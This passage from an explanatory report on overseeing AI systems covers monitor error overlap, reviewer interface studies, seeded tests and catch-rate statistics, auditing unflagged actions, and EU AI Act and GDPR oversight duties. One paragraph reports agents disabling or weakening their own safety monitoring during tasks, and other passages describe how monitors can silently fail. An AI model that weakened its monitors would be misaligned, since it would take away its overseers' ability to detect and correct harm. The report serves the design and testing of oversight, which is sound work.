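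To measure the overlap, the company can run both monitors on actions it knows to be harmful, including ones planted as tests, and count how many both miss. Suppose that out of 200 such actions, one monitor misses 22, the other misses 60, and both miss 14. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss only 6.6. The correlation between their misses is about 0.26. With so few cases, the true share that both miss could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The company should also count misses separately for each severe kind of harm.

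Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The company could ask each monitor separately whether an action stays within the user's request and whether it goes beyond it. If both monitors answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whichever answer is right. The test can't detect an error when a monitor's two answers are consistent with each other, and a monitor trained to avoid contradicting itself will make mostly errors of that kind.

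### Keeping reviewers able to judge

The design of a reviewer's screen can encourage people to redo the AI's work instead of overseeing it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people experienced in grading computer science or psychology. An AI had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to oversee its work. Most started regrading every answer, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to focus on unusual answers, extreme marks and students just below the pass mark.

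The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, because such buttons encourage people to regrade everything. Leaving them out suits an audit of grades that someone can still change, but not an action like deleting a database, which should wait for explicit approval. The workshops didn't test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors.

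A longer study followed people who had oversight as part of their real job. Faas and colleagues accompanied eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months, during which an AI assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. After about two months they made six changes:

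| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued it, because they could focus on interesting ones |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued the sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| A change to the assistant based on their feedback | Gave the work more purpose, but happened only once |
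| Saving a conversation for later | Mentioned little, though one tutor used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Helped some tutors intervene directly, but students couldn't reply |

The tutors remained unsure whether their comments made any difference. They also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had settled how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can only display a standard that someone has already set. The study covered eight people and only about three weeks with the new features, and it measured their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. But its practical lesson is easy to follow. Reviewers should have a written standard and regularly hear what happened as a result of their decisions.

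In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the usual design of agents makes their overseers worse at the job. They build on Bainbridge's point about lost practice, adding that the user has to pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of actions and approve each step at once. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training then produces agents whose plans are even easier to skim. Nobody has shown that this loop occurs in practice. Much of the evidence for lost skill also comes from people who use AI for their own tasks, so applying it to full-time reviewers is partly a guess. Still, the possibility of such a loop is a good reason to correct monitors and agents using confirmed outcomes, not approvals alone.

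Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, including these:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in advance | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Takes longer |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Suits only changes that someone can undo |
| Tracking reviewers | Software notices when review time falls but the approval rate doesn't | Can become workplace surveillance |
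| Planted errors | A reviewer who misses one gets a break, a different task or retraining | Uses up review time |
| Practice without AI | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves | Uses up working time |
| Separate roles | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the action | Needs more people |

OpenAI's session monitor doesn't follow the last of these, because it lets the user decide whether the model continues. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so a company should require a second person's approval for severe actions. Reviewers in the illustrative company have time to practice. An hour a day for each reviewer would cut the team's capacity from 2,000 cases to 1,750, still enough for the 1,511 that the two checks send.

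Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They partly accept that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that tools cannot fix an exhausting shift or a target that rewards fast approval. They also acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance.

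### Who oversees the monitors

A broken monitor produces no alerts, so it looks the same as a working monitor that has found nothing to report. The company therefore needs a separate program that regularly sends each monitor a test case and raises an alarm if no score comes back. Someone should also investigate when the number of alerts changes sharply. A drop from 1,089 alerts a day to 400 may mean that the agents have improved, or that a software update has cut off part of what the monitor reads.

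Agents can cause such failures themselves. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. An agent should have no permission to change its monitors, their thresholds or the logs, and the logs should go to a system where the agent can't overwrite them. People who benefit from fewer interruptions shouldn't be able to change the thresholds, and each change needs a recorded reason.

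Adding another model to supervise the monitors creates one more model to check, and it helps even less if it misses the same things they do. The company eventually has to rely on checks simple enough for a person to verify, such as whether a test case raised an alert or whether the restored files match the backup. Random checks of unflagged actions are another way to test the monitors. They belong to the systemic layer, because a reviewer handling one alert at a time never sees the actions the monitors didn't flag.

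### Deciding or administering

A system like this may turn people who used to decide cases into administrators who clear queues and adjust thresholds. One tutor in the three-month study said reviewing the assistant "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor", and some graders in the workshops felt useless. If people lose interest in the work as well as practice at it, the human judgement the system relies on may become a formality.

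Attention saved on routine cases can go to the consequential ones. There is a little support for this in the workshops, where one participant looked for students at risk of failing because of an AI error and had a better experience than the rest of the group. People who set a standard or threshold are also making a real decision, with more effect than any single approval, provided that they understand the work and have the authority to change the system.

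But the saved attention goes to consequential cases only if the organisation reserves it for them. The illustrative company's reviewers could review about 500 more cases a day than the two checks send them. Managers could use that time for difficult cases and practice, or add more agents until the queue is full again. Even when managers choose well, the reply doesn't answer the objection for everyone. An applicant whose loan refusal never reached a reviewer doesn't benefit from careful review of other cases, unless the applicant can ask a person to reconsider the refusal.

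## Testing whether the oversight works, and what the law requires

Asking a person to reconsider a refusal helps an applicant only if that person can tell when a refusal is wrong. An organisation can measure this by planting decisions it knows to be bad among the real ones and counting how many its oversight stops. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a similar test that airports already use in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Software inserts fictional threats into baggage X-rays at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn at once whether they caught each one.

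### Planting bad decisions

Testers should insert the planted cases at the start of the process, before any automated check. If they put them straight into the reviewers' queue, they won't find out if a monitor never sends such cases to anyone. The software also has to make a planted action harmless even if everyone approves it, so that a planted overdose can't reach a patient. Testers should count a case as stopped only if the process would have halted the action in time, so an alert that a reviewer opens an hour after a deletion counts as a miss.

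Reviewers should know that the tests take place, but not which cases are planted. The planted cases should be about as hard to recognise as real mistakes, so past incidents the reviewers haven't seen are a good source. They should also be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In the staffing example, 90 of the 1,089 daily alerts are harmful, and adding ten planted cases would raise the harmful share only from 8.3% to 9.1%. But if reviewers checked 2,000 random actions, two of them harmful, ten planted cases would make harmful actions six times as common.

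Suppose the oversight stops all 60 planted cases. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so a perfect score on 60 cases still allows a true miss rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this limit. A single miss in 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss, or a month of testing at ten a day. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

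The same 60 cases provide very little information about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers split them evenly, each gets six, and a reviewer who misses 30% of bad decisions will still catch all six about 12% of the time.

### Measuring what the reviewer adds

A high catch rate doesn't show that the reviewers are responsible for it. Suppose a company has an automated check on every change to its live systems and also requires a person to approve each one. Over several months, it plants 200 harmful changes and 200 acceptable ones, and records what the check and the person each decide without seeing the other's answer. The results might look like this:

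| Arrangement | Harmful changes that would have done damage | Acceptable changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No check and no reviewer | 190 | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 10 |
| Automated check alone | 30 | 6 |
| Both, and either can stop a change | 24 | 15 |

Ten of the harmful changes would have failed anyway, for example because the agent lacked a permission, so they do not count as prevented by the check or the reviewer. Working alone, the reviewer prevents 130 of the other 190, but adds only six to those the automated check prevents. With so few cases, the true addition could be anywhere from about 1% to 7% of damaging changes. The reviewer also stops an additional nine acceptable changes. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm the six changes would have done, since one of them might have deleted the customer database.

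Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways people can reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the combination does better than either alone. Testing the first requires a drill in which the system stops without warning and someone has to continue the work. Planted errors test the second, and a comparison like the one above tests the third.

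### Override rates and other indicators

Seeded tests take effort, so organisations often rely on numbers that their software already collects:

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A sudden change in the system or in how people review it | Whether the overrides and approvals were right |
| Seconds per decision | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Whether a slower reviewer was thinking about the case |
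| Reviewer agreement | An unclear standard, if reviewers often disagree | Whether reviewers who agree are right |
| Alert backlog | Too few reviewers for the number of alerts | Whether a short queue reflects good staffing, hasty approvals or a broken monitor |

A low override rate is especially easy to misread. Here are two invented systems that each make 10,000 decisions:

| | Good system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
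|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 100 | 500 |
| Bad decisions stopped | 80 | 70 |
| Acceptable decisions stopped | 0 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Bad decisions that go ahead | 20 | 430 |

The override rates are identical, but the second arrangement lets through more than 20 times as many bad decisions. A seeded test would easily distinguish the two arrangements, because the first reviewer catches 80% of bad decisions and the second catches 14%.

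Real override rates are just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust the system, or they may not have been judging independently. Sometimes override rates are low because staff lack authority. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.

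Reviewers can also agree without reading carefully. If two people each approve 97% of cases at random, they will agree about 94% of the time, because 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94. An organisation should therefore compare the agreement it observes with the agreement expected by chance. Even agreement well above chance may only mean that the same persuasive explanation misled both reviewers.

### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

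Planted cases cover only the failures that testers thought of. To look for others, auditors have to examine real decisions that no monitor flagged. They should review these in an unlabeled mix with flagged decisions, because auditors who know a monitor passed a case may read it less critically.

In the staffing example, the screen leaves 98,911 actions a day unflagged, and ten of those are harmful. If auditors check 3,000 at random, they will most likely find none of the ten. Finding none is still consistent with a harmful share of 0.1%, or 99 missed actions a day. The screen flags 90 harmful actions a day, so as far as the auditors can tell, its catch rate might be as low as 48%.

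They can use their time better by sampling some kinds of action more heavily, such as severe ones or those that scored just below the threshold, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose they check one in ten of the actions near the threshold and one in 500 of the rest, and find three harmful actions in the first group and one in the second. Their estimate is 3 × 10 + 1 × 500 = 530 missed actions. Nearly all of that comes from a single case, so the estimate is very uncertain, but ignoring the second group would give 30, which is far more misleading.

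The EDPS notes that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample may have no remedy. It recommends appeals, complaint forms and anonymous reporting to collect evidence from those affected. This evidence is skewed towards refusals, because applicants may contest a refusal but hardly anyone complains about a loan that the bank should have refused.

### When nobody learns the right answer

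For some decisions, such as the sepsis doses, nobody learns the correct answer even afterwards. Similarly, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

One option is to have independent experts judge the cases without seeing what the system or the reviewer decided. The experts will sometimes disagree, and the results should show this. Suppose they all consider 40 doses unsafe and are split on another 20. If the reviewer stopped 32 of the 40 and eight of the 20, the catch rate is 80% on the clear cases. If the disputed doses are included, the rate could be from 62% to 83%, depending on which of them were unsafe.

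A bank can learn more by granting a small random share of the borderline loans it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays. A hospital can't experiment with doses that its doctors consider dangerous, but it could randomly assign wards to different forms of oversight and compare survival. Detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 28% would take about 8,000 patients in each group if the hospital randomised patients individually, and more if it randomised whole wards.

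When neither method is practical, the organisation can still check whether the reviewer had the relevant facts, respected the written limits and decided similar cases the same way. A good result is evidence of a careful process, but the organisation shouldn't present it as a catch rate.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market) and concern what it must enable the overseer to do.

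| Clause | What it requires | Whether an opaque system can comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Yes, if they can notice trouble and act in time |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Partly, because an unfair refusal can look ordinary |
| 14(3) | Measures fit the risk, autonomy and context, and the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | Yes, since fixed limits and monitors don't depend on interpretation |
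| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies | Partly, because tests reveal some limitations but not all |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | Yes, though awareness may not change their decisions |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can correctly interpret the output, taking account of the available tools | Depends on what "interpret" means |
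| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes in form, but they need a way to know when, and some actions are irreversible |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, if a safe state exists |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Yes, if they can compare the person with the record themselves |

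The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must ensure that the double check in Article 14(5) is carried out. This check isn't required in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it counts as disproportionate under EU or national law.

Clause 14(4)(c) is the hardest for an opaque system to meet. If a head-scan tool gives a 30% probability of bleeding, a radiologist can interpret that correctly by knowing that about 30 in 100 such scans turned out to show a bleed, without knowing how the network arrived at 30%. This reading fits the clause's wording, which refers to the system's output and not its reasoning. It also fits the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which acknowledges that it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision. A stricter reading might require some grasp of the reasons, at least where nobody can check the output against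 the facts. The clause doesn't apply yet, so no court has settled which reading is correct.

The awareness described in Article 14(4)(b) may be hard to achieve. In the trial with causal-inference experts, most participants didn't mention the agent when they explained choices it had influenced. A general on-screen warning probably wouldn't have shown them which choices the agent had influenced.

Article 14 doesn't specify a catch rate or require anyone to measure one. A provider could offer a clear screen, good documentation and a stop button without knowing whether overseers would stop any harmful decisions. Seeded tests would at least give "effectively" in the article's first paragraph a measurable meaning.

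According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A bank that wants to audit ten-year loans would need to keep its records for much longer, as far as data protection law allows.

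### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Its amended Article 113 gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

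Under the original schedule, the rules would apply to the loan system from 2 August 2026 and would normally apply to the head-scan tool from 2 August 2027. An ordinary coding agent like Grigorev's probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even though it can delete a company's database.

A system put on the market before the requirements apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit specific requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Machinery now follows its own regulation, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to it by August 2028.

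### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

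In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan, and that person wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused a consumer loan in almost every instance when the applicant's score was poor.

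The Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the scoring company could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender usually couldn't explain the score, which would leave a gap in protection. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If a bank's staff almost never depart from a score, the bank should treat that as a warning, although the staff may have examined other evidence and agreed with the score.

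Human intervention can help even when nobody can explain the score. An applicant may point out that the bank recorded the wrong income or confused them with someone of the same name. The reviewer can verify this and reconsider the loan without knowing how the system weighed the information.

### Whether a duty of oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial-release experiments with Chen, thinks that laws like these can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human reviewer makes the algorithms seem safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

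The EDPS paper describes several cases that fit this argument. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically identified supposed overpayments of welfare, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but performance targets rewarded the number they issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. The paper also cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals that the paper describes, overseers were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

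Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of the legal duty can reply that the AI Act doesn't treat a reviewer as a substitute for a sound system. Article 14(2) is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and risk management, have been applied. A provider can't escape those requirements by adding a reviewer. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk. This answers the claim that the law excuses faulty systems well, but managers may still test less because they expect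 a person to catch the errors, a risk the EDPS also warns about.

Defenders can respond to the concern about blame by pointing to Article 26, which makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers authority and support. But the Polish advisers also had authority on paper, so much depends on whether regulators examine overseers' working conditions as well as their job descriptions. Seeded tests would help, because if most reviewers miss the same planted cases, the fault probably lies with the task or the tools.

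The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS summarises, would keep human oversight but design it to allow for overseers who may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of the oversight. People affected could challenge it in court. Laux's proposal accepts much of Green's criticism. The EDPS also supports human oversight but wants institutional review alongside it, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says some systems should be banned.

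Another defence of human oversight is that someone refused a loan may reasonably want a person to hear their side and answer for the result, even if reviewers don't make decisions more accurate on average. Green's evidence about missed errors doesn't refute this defence, but the defence supports a right to be heard on request more than a rule that someone must sign every decision.

A practical difficulty with Green's proposal is that oversight may work in a trial but fail after months of routine. An organisation could partly solve this by first running the system without letting it affect anyone, then using it on a limited number of cases, including some with planted errors, and continuing to test for as long as the system operates. Somebody would also have to set the standard that the oversight must meet. Missing 5% of errors might be acceptable for small loans but not for drug doses.
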